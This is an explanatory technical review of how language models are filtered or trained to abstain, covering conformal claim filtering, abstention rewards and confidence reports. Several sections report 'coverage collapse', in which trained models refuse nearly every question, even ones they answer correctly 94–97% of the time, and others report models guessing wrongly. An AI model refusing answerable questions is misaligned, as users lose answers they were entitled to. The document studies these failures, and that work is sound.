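Some questions need more than one search. To find out where the person who catalogued Pennine mosses was born, a system might first search for the catalogue, learn that Varrow wrote it, and then search for her birthplace. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied conformal filtering to answers built this way, with up to three rounds of search. They used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, on three sets of questions.

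Each set had only 60 questions, 30 for setting the cut-off and 30 for testing it. Rehman and Yeh repeated the split 100 times, but always with the same 60 answers, so the repeats don't make up for the small sample. With 30 labelled answers and a 5% limit, *k* is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the single worst labelled answer determines the cut-off.

At the 5% limit, the filter should in theory give a success rate of 30/31, or 97%. Across the six combinations of model and question set, the actual rate was 95.8% to 97.2%, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. However, only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers kept any claims, and the filter removed at least two-thirds of the claims in every case. The table shows two of the question sets with GPT-4o-mini.

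| Error limit | Natural Questions: non-empty | Natural Questions: non-empty answers fully supported | TriviaQA: non-empty | TriviaQA: non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| 10% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

A stricter limit made the surviving answers more reliable on TriviaQA but hardly did so on Natural Questions, where almost all of the improvement in the success rate came from emptying more answers. The 72% may be too high, because it averages the rates from the 100 splits with equal weight, although each split had only about three surviving answers. The overall success rate of 96.4% implies that 3.6% of all answers kept an unsupported claim. Since 9.7% of all answers survived, about 63% of the surviving answers were fully supported.

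The scoring method is probably part of the reason. It multiplies the question's similarity to a retrieved document by that document's similarity to the claim. A page saying that Varrow became a professor in 1934 is very similar to the claim that she became one in 1931, so the false claim gets a high score. A few such claims among the labelled answers raise the cut-off for every answer.

The extra searches seem to matter less. The only available comparison uses Llama on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. At the 5% limit, 21% of answers were non-empty with one round of search and 22% with several.

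*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, let the model decide whether to search again and replaced GPT-4o-mini with the much newer GPT-6 Luna. The sample sizes and the type of score stayed the same. On Natural Questions at the 5% limit, 17% of Luna's answers were non-empty. Of those, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% of its unfiltered answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept slightly more answers than Luna on all three question sets. The comparison is rough because each model labelled its own claims, but using a better model to write the answers apparently doesn't prevent empty ones if the score can't separate true claims from false ones.

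### Removing claims or withholding the answer

Withholding a long answer also discards its true claims. Only about 25% of Mohri and Hashimoto's biographies were entirely true. Even if a system could identify every flawed biography, if it could only accept or reject whole ones, it would have to withhold at least 55% of them to keep the flawed ones it released to 20% of the total. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter instead removed about half of the claims from most biographies. Readers get a similar amount of text either way, but with the filter they learn something about almost every person described.

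Partial answers can be useful in mathematics too. GPT-4 had to add three powers of *i*, the square root of −1, and got one of them wrong. The filter deleted only that step, whereas withholding the whole answer would also have discarded the two correct ones. The reader had only one power left to work out.

But removing claims can make an answer misleading. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, with a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. After filtering, only a short biography of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes remained. A user who wanted the American football player of the same name would get an answer about the wrong man, with no sign of doubt. The filtered answer still satisfies the guarantee because every remaining claim is true.

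*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtering often leaves a response incomplete or unhelpful because claims depend on one another. A language model can join the remaining claims into readable prose, but it may invent something in the process. Mohri and Hashimoto's simplest version of the method assumes that this step neither adds nor drops a claim.

For reasoning tasks, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that maps which steps depend on which, then filters them so that the remaining steps still form a coherent argument. The method needs a correct map, which may not be available in practice.

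Withholding the whole answer avoids these problems, and the user knows to look elsewhere. A filtered answer could include a similar warning that some claims were removed, but the user still wouldn't know what was missing.

A system can make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. For example, "Varrow became a professor in the 1930s" is true even though "1931" is wrong. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme study this trade-off between detail and accuracy in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof also covers this approach, but here the labelled answers determine how vague the claims must be instead of how many to remove.

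## Training a model to decide when not to answer

Abstention training changes the model itself, whereas conformal filtering leaves the model as it is and removes doubtful claims from its text. Early abstention methods gave the model examples to copy. Newer methods use rewards, which usually work better but sometimes produce a model that refuses almost every question.

### Learning from examples of "I don't know"

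The best-known early method is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023). According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the developer marks the questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. If the model wrongly says that Edith Varrow became a professor in 1931, the developer pairs the question "When did Edith Varrow become a professor?" with "I don't know" in the training set. A milder version keeps the answer and adds a statement that the model is unsure.

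The labels depend heavily on how many times the developer asks each question. In its version of R-Tuning, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers per question and labelled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least one of 256 answers right 92% of the time (1 − 0.99^256), so the training will usually teach it to answer a question that it gets wrong 99 times out of 100. But if the developer asks only once, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being labelled "I don't know".

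R-Tuning reduces errors but also prevents many correct answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on Natural Questions. Wrong answers fell from 55% of questions to 18%, and right answers fell from 39% to 25%. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) describe the same trade-off in two studies from 2024. The trained models were more accurate on the questions they answered but gave fewer correct answers overall.

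Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had more trouble in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used R-Tuning, labelling every question that Granite 3.3 2B, a very small model, got wrong as "I don't know". After training on these labels, the model replied "I don't know" about 60% of the time, and later reinforcement learning could not undo the damage. On competition mathematics, it ended up getting 21% of questions right and 34% wrong. A second copy, trained with randomly chosen "I don't know" labels, got 35% right and 26% wrong. A third copy, which skipped the label training, answered everything and got 66% right. Of the questions each copy answered, the third got 34% wrong, compared with 43% for the random labels and 61% for R-Tuning, so in this test neither set of labels taught the model which questions to decline.

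The labels also go out of date, because they describe the model as it was before training. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama's share of right answers on Natural Questions from 39% to 56%. Using labels from before that training would train the model to decline many questions it could now answer. For example, if Llama had learned to answer 1934 for Varrow's professorship, it would still be trained to say "I don't know".

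To test the effect, Wei and colleagues added such fixed labels to a training method that otherwise needed none, and gave the model a bonus for abstaining on the marked questions. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 percentage points, averaged over four test sets. The researchers attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model changed, which is plausible, though the difference is small.

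### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning scores the answers that the model writes during training, so the scores reflect what it can do at that moment. If only right answers earn points, training encourages guessing for the same reason that accuracy tests do. A ternary reward instead gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. As with Kalai and colleagues' penalty for tests, answering pays only above a threshold:

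*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so it should answer. At λ = 4 the threshold is 80%, and answering earns 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, so it should abstain.

The rewards for answering and abstaining must suit the purpose of the training. Liang and colleagues want to teach a model to recognize questions that lack necessary information. On these questions, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. On answerable questions, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", so even a guess that is almost certain to be wrong is better than abstaining. The same rewards would discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know a fact.

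Most of the methods below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of replies to each question, and each reply receives a reward. GRPO calculates a reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

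The table shows two groups of eight replies with λ = 1.

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

Training encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right. Nobody has to label the questions in advance as known or unknown.

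### What TruthRL achieved

TruthRL is GRPO with a ternary reward and λ = 1. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was right. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when the model was given retrieved documents. The abstention and risk figures are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

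| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Examples of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

The ternary reward avoided about five errors for every right answer it lost, compared with rewarding only right answers. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the model rewarded only for right answers was wrong on nearly all the questions. Without retrieved documents, errors fell from 53% to 21% and right answers from 32% to 31%, averaged over four test sets.

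Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of −0.5 or +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 is best. Their measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0, which partly determines this result. By that measure, a reward of 0 scores 37.2 and +0.5 scores 34.7. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on what an abstention is worth in the intended use.

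The judge matters as much as the reward. When the researchers replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. This check probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so the model appears to lose points for answering even when it knows the answer.

### How models learn to refuse everything

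Models can come to refuse nearly every question even when the judge works well, a failure known as coverage collapse. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw it in a 7-billion-parameter model that searches Wikipedia before answering. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining, so abstaining was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was below 5%. The trained model refused 99.9% of the test questions, although the same model got 49% right when trained with no reward for abstaining.

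Such a small reward can do this because GRPO scores each reply relative to the others in its group. If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, the rewards hardly differ, so their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns the 0.05 into an advantage of 2.65. A reward of 1 would give exactly the same advantage. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions. Each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and the learning stops.

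Starting with a model that is often right reduces the danger, because it produces more groups in which an abstention scores below average. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first trained their model on 5,000 examples of search and reasoning from a stronger model. It then refused only 44% of the time, even with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining.

### Why nothing pulls the model back

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why this penalty can fail to prevent a collapse, even though the original model answers most questions.

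Suppose the model answers a question with probability *a*, which depends on an internal score *v*. A high score makes an answer likely and a low one makes a refusal likely. Training adjusts *v*, and two forces act on it:

- from the reward: *a*(1 − *a*) · [*p* − λ(1 − *p*)]
- from the pull towards the original model: *a*(1 − *a*) · β(*v*₀ − *v*)

Here *v*₀ is the original model's score and β is the strength of the pull. Both forces contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. At that point, the reward for answering an easy question and the pull back both have almost no effect. The distance *v*₀ − *v* grows as the model moves away, but far too slowly to offset the shrinking factor.

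This explains why the model abstains, but not why it stops answering questions it can answer correctly. The theory explains that only under two more conditions. First, answering every question must lose points on average. Second, the model must score all questions through a limited shared signal, so that pushing it to abstain on hard questions also lowers the score for easy ones. If each question had its own independent score, the model would learn the correct threshold.

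Che and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated mix of questions that the model gets right 90% and 20% of the time. With equal numbers of each and λ = 4.5, answering everything scores about −1.5 per question, refusing everything scores 0, and the best policy, answering only the easy half, scores 0.225. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from answering less. In the simulation, the model could tell the two kinds apart only imperfectly, so the best achievable coverage was 47%, but the model trained with the penalty answered nothing.

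During the collapse, the average reward rises steadily from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve. A developer needs to track coverage as well to notice the problem.

Jha and colleagues' experiments fit the condition about losing points well, although the team did not design them to test it. They trained two small models, Granite and Qwen3 4B, on medical multiple-choice questions, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward *r* for abstaining. Under this scoring, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below (1 + *r*)/2. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen3 4B got 67.5%.

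| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as soon as the threshold rose above its accuracy of 46.8%. Qwen's accuracy stayed above the threshold throughout, and its abstention rate never jumped in this way. The test sets had only about 100 questions, but Granite's jump is much too large to be noise.

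### Experiments on a collapsing model

Che and colleagues also deliberately produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They mixed questions that the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. Each reply had to begin with a marker for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers read the exact probability of an answer. They did not divide by the standard deviation in these runs, so that step could not have caused the collapse.

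On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was below 0.0001. When the researchers forced the model to reply, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. All three runs gave the same result.

In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that errors on hard questions had made the model abstain on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's force and the pull towards the original model were both almost zero, as the theory predicts.

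A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. The model refused every question for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the easy ones. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would keep training for that long without getting any answers.

These experiments are clearly limited because the researchers used a single family of models, built the mix of questions to meet their conditions, and required each model to start by choosing whether to answer or refuse. They did not test models that reason at length before deciding, as ordinary models can.

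### How the threshold moves to one half

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which questions the model learns to answer. Suppose the model has become so cautious that a group of *G* replies contains one answer and *G* − 1 abstentions. If the answer's reward is *r*, the group's average is *r*/*G* and its standard deviation is |*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*. The answer's advantage is therefore

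(*r* − *r*/*G*) / (|*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = ±√(*G* − 1)

The size of *r* cancels out, leaving only its sign. In a group of eight, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one has −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training then behaves as if λ were 1, with a threshold of 50%.

At λ = 4.5, for example, the model should answer only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right. A cautious model will instead learn to answer questions on which its chance is 60% or 70%, making the errors that the higher penalty was meant to prevent. When answers are common, the designed penalty has more influence and pushes the model towards abstaining. For questions in this range, Che and colleagues calculate that the model ends up answering roughly once per group, so group size affects the answer rate more than the penalty does. They confirmed that λ drops out by training a simple four-parameter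 gate on top of a frozen model with penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

Some training programs discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. It only changes how many samples each training step uses.

### Why some runs succeed anyway

TruthRL used a ternary reward and did not collapse, which seems to contradict the theory. Che and colleagues offer two explanations. First, TruthRL has λ = 1, so shifting the threshold to one half changes nothing. Second, its training questions came with retrieved documents and may have been easy enough that answering all of them would not lose points.

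Wei and colleagues' figures support the second explanation for the runs with retrieval. Before training, Llama with retrieval got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so answering scored slightly more than abstaining. Without retrieval, Llama got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong, and Qwen2.5 7B got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, answering everything without retrieval would have lost points. Yet after training, Llama still answered 55% of the questions and Qwen 34%.

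Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *UCPO*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.8 for abstaining, so answering scores better on average only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. On MMLU-Redux, one of the two test sets, the original model was right only 65% of the time, but the trained model still answered about 83% of the questions, a figure calculated from the published scores.

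Losing points on average is thus necessary but not sufficient for the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. Their theory also requires a limited shared signal. Larger models may be better at telling easy questions from hard ones and so may learn to decline only the hard ones, but this is a guess because nobody has measured the signal in the successful runs. A developer can at least check whether a model loses points on average by calculating its average reward for answering every training question. If that average is negative, easier questions, retrieved documents or a lower penalty would reduce the risk of collapse.

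### Rewards that follow what the model knows

Several methods still let the model choose to abstain but vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. KARL samples a group of answers to each question and uses them to test whether the model knows the answer. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1. KARL repeats this test at every training step, so the results can't become outdated.

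KARL also trains in two stages to avoid an early collapse. On part of the data, the first stage rewards only right answers, so groups that contain only errors and abstentions have no effect there. The second stage applies the KARL reward to all the data. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with risk calculated from their figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
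|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 59% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 43% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 44% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 25% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 28% |

Gao and colleagues' conclusion that KARL reduces errors while maintaining accuracy holds in comparison with the untrained model, but rewarding only right answers produced 13.6 points more right answers than KARL did. Compared with the ternary reward, KARL answered another 13% of the questions and got about 60% of those right. Those extra answers are a modest gain if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and a loss if errors do much more harm. Only a comparison at equal coverage could show whether KARL is better at choosing which questions to decline.

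KARL's test for whether the model knows an answer is also lenient, because one right answer in a group is enough to pass. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and answers eight times, at least one answer will be right in 83% of groups, so KARL will usually punish abstention even though the model is wrong four times out of five. This may be part of the reason KARL's risk is higher than the ternary reward's.

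Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead estimate *p*, the model's chance of answering each question correctly, before training. Abstaining earns a reward of 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ encourages the model to answer. For a question with *p* = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2. They also lower the reward whenever the model abstains more often than expected, which partly makes up for outdated estimates.

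At γ = 0.2, the share of right answers fell from 55% to 53%, while precision on the answered questions rose from 56% to 66%. The advantage over a fixed reward was smaller at similar refusal rates. With γ = 0.25, the model refused 22.5% of questions and got 50.9% right, while with a fixed reward of 0.2 it refused 23.9% and got 48.8% right. The benefit was clearer when training started without the search examples, because the fixed reward then caused a collapse and the adjusted reward did not.

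### Adjusting the advantage instead of the reward

Changing the reward for abstaining also changes the group's average reward, and with it the advantages of right and wrong answers. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then adding 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. The adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt is wrong to −1 when every attempt is right. Putting the same adjustment into the reward instead lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

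Pan and colleagues criticize the ternary reward for its fixed threshold of 50%, but their adjustment changes sign at the same point. It pushes the model harder toward answering or abstaining without moving the threshold, and the gains are accordingly small. Their method, TIAR, beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, but a result at least that good would happen by chance about a third of the time. They also trained each method only once.

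UCPO separates the calculations more completely. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and gives abstentions the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor γ. If the shares of right, wrong and abstaining replies in the group are *R*, *W* and *U*, the factor is

γ = *W*/(*U* + *W*) · (1 − *U*) − *R*/(*R* + *W*) · *U*

In a group with one right answer, six errors and one abstention, γ is 0.73, so training strongly encourages abstention. With one right answer, one error and six abstentions, γ is −0.34, so training discourages it. The reward for abstaining turns into a penalty as abstentions become more common. The program skips groups that have no right answers or no wrong ones, including the groups containing only errors and abstentions that cause problems in ordinary GRPO.

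Zeng and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that were too hard for Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 19% right. A fixed reward of 0.5 or more made the model abstain on everything during training. With UCPO, it abstained on 39% of the test problems, and 28% of its answers were right. When the researchers replaced the changing factor with a fixed one, abstentions rose to 80%, so the changing factor seems to keep the model from abstaining on everything.

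UCPO did less well on general knowledge. Precision on the answered questions rose from 49% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 59%, but an F1 score that also counts lost right answers fell from 49% to 43%. The model abstained on 47% of these questions. Zeng and colleagues point out that the questions were multiple choice, so some of the lost right answers were lucky guesses. This plausibly explains part of the drop, but UCPO doesn't remove the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping right answers.

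### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be right. The system applies a threshold only when the model is in use, and withholds answers whose reported confidence falls below it. If the model answers "1931" with a confidence of 40% and the threshold is 50%, the user sees "I don't know". Because the model never chooses between answering and refusing during training, it can't get stuck refusing.

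The reports must be honest for this to work. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a report that matches the true probability. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the penalty for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

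| Reported confidence | Charge if right | Charge if wrong | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A model gets the lowest average Brier penalty by honestly reporting its chance of being right. But the Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model with a 30% chance of being right could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 point for a right answer. If a model honestly reports its chance of being right, *p*, its average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*.

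Some proper scoring rules don't work when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct and the model honestly reports 50% confidence, the average penalty is 0.69 and the average reward for correctness is 0.5, for a total of −0.19. The model would do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which scores 0.

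Che and colleagues add that a right answer should earn more than 1 point. With 1 point, the average reward is *p*², which is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains very little from a slight improvement. With 2 points, the average reward is *p* + *p*², which rises by at least as much as *p* does.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, some of them with the paragraphs needed to answer removed. The model answered 63.0% of questions correctly after ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.1% after training with their method. The average gap between its reported confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with their method.

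A small gap is not enough for deciding which answers to withhold, however. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence for every answer has no gap, but its reports can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The more relevant measure is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. This was 0.69 for the trained reports and 0.50, no better than chance, for the ordinary model's reports. A simpler score that needs no extra training, the average probability the ordinary model gave to the words of its answer, reached 0.72. On these questions, then, training brought reported confidence closer to actual accuracy but didn't rank answers better than the simpler score, although the trained reports did rank them better on unfamiliar questions.

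Che and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on their mix of easy and hard questions. The model that could abstain stopped answering, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model that reported its confidence improved from 47% to about 80% in coverage and from 43% to 69% in accuracy. In the simulation with λ = 4.5, answering only when the reported confidence was above a threshold achieved 97% of the best possible score.

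These reports came from a small probe that read the model's internal state, not from a number the model wrote. Che and colleagues acknowledge not testing written confidence, and they cite evidence that it reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues used written confidence, but their main tests measured how closely it matched actual accuracy and how well it ranked answers, not how many errors remained after applying a cut-off.

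As in selective answering, the operator sets the threshold, so a hospital could require 90% and a quiz app 50% with the same model.

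## Comparing methods at the same answer rate

A fair comparison between thresholds and abstention training has to hold the answer rate constant. Most published rankings don't, so which model ranks first can depend on the choice of score.

### Two models with the same score

AA-Omniscience, the test of hard factual questions by Jackson and colleagues, has good examples. Their company, Artificial Analysis (2026), released version 1.1 on October 27, 2026. It drops questions that were public or had become too easy, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once without any tools.

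As before, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers. In late October, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. The table also includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score. The figures for the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the coverage, the risk and Fable's hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores, ignoring partly correct answers.

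| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 22% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Coverage | 90% | 63% | 50% |
| Risk | 24% | 7% | 4% |

Fable and Argon have the same net score, but out of every 100 questions Fable gets 20 more right and 20 more wrong than Argon. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index. With those weights, Argon gets 9.6 out of 15 points, Fable gets 8.4, and a model that declined every question would get 5.

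A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It probably declined to answer almost every question.

The most accurate models still guess often. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 17, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but Astra's hallucination rate is 59%.

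We can't tell from any of these scores whether Argon is better than Fable at recognizing its own errors. Argon answers about 50 questions and gets two wrong. If Fable answered only the 50 questions it was most confident about, it might get ten wrong or none.

### Matching the answer rate

Matched coverage means comparing the risk of two systems when they answer the same share of questions. Suppose a model trained to abstain answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong, a risk of 30%. The other system answers all 1,000, and a confidence estimator ranks its answers. The researcher keeps the 500 with the highest confidence. If 170 of those are wrong, the risk is 34%, and the trained model is better at that answer rate.

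Repeating this at every answer rate gives a curve for the system with the threshold. The trained model gives a single point on the same chart, so the two can only be compared at that point's answer rate.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same answer rate and asked why one has a lower risk than another. At a fixed answer rate, a method can have a lower risk only if it produces fewer wrong answers or withholds more of the wrong ones.

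To separate the two, they start from the answers that the model gave before any abstention method was applied. The errors that remain afterwards are the original errors, minus those that the method corrected, plus the right answers that it spoiled, minus the wrong answers that it withheld. Dividing by the number of answers given turns this into a formula for the risk *r* at coverage *c*:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − G_ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · G_dis

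Here *r*₀ is the share of questions the original model got wrong. G_ans measures how much the method improves the answers it gives. It is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis measures how well the method chooses which questions to withhold. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

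Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a system withholds 50 answers, of which 35 were wrong. Five errors remain among 50 answers, so the risk is 10%. The formula gives the same result with *r*₀ = 0.4, *c* = 0.5, G_ans = 0 and G_dis = 35/50 = 0.7:

0.4/0.5 − 0 − 1 · 0.7 = 0.1

If the system had withheld 50 answers at random, about 20 of them would have been wrong and the risk would have stayed at 40%. If training had also corrected four of the answers given and made one correct answer wrong, G_ans would have been 3/50 = 0.06 and the risk would have fallen to 4%.

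The arithmetic is exact, but G_dis scores every withheld question by the original model's answer. If a model learned in training that Edith Varrow became a professor in 1934 but still declined the question, the formula counts this as a good decision because the original model would have wrongly written 1931. So G_dis is not a pure measure of how well a trained model identifies the questions it would get wrong.

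### Four confidence estimators

The result for the system with the threshold depends on the estimator that ranks its answers. Zhang and colleagues used four:

- Token probability is the average log-probability that the model gave to the pieces of words in its final answer. If "1931" consisted of two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average would correspond to a probability of about 0.67.
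- Self-rating shows the model the question and its own answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".
- Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the question ten more times, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. If a group contains a share *p* of the answers, the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. Ten identical answers give 0, while six answers of 1934, three of 1931 and one of 1938 give 0.90.
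- A hidden-state probe reads the model's internal state at the end of its reply. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in that state by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. It learns the weights from answers already marked right or wrong.

Semantic entropy scores the question rather than the particular answer, so in the example, the replies "1938" and "1934" would get the same score.

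### Where the advantage of abstention training comes from

Zhang and colleagues first compared three of these estimators with TruthRL, which uses a ternary reward. They used three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3 8B) and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). The estimators ranked the original models' answers. The table shows averages over the nine combinations at TruthRL's answer rate.

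| Method | Withheld questions originally wrong (G_dis) | Gain from better answers (G_ans) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Self-rating | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL looks much better than token probability at choosing which answers to withhold, but no better than semantic entropy. It had a lower risk than semantic entropy on average because it gave better answers. That makes sense, since its reward also trains the model to answer correctly, while a threshold doesn't change the answers.

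With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, for instance, TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%, while semantic entropy had a risk of 22.1% at the same answer rate. Compared with semantic entropy, TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk by 6.1 points, and its slightly worse choices about which answers to withhold raised it by 0.2 points.

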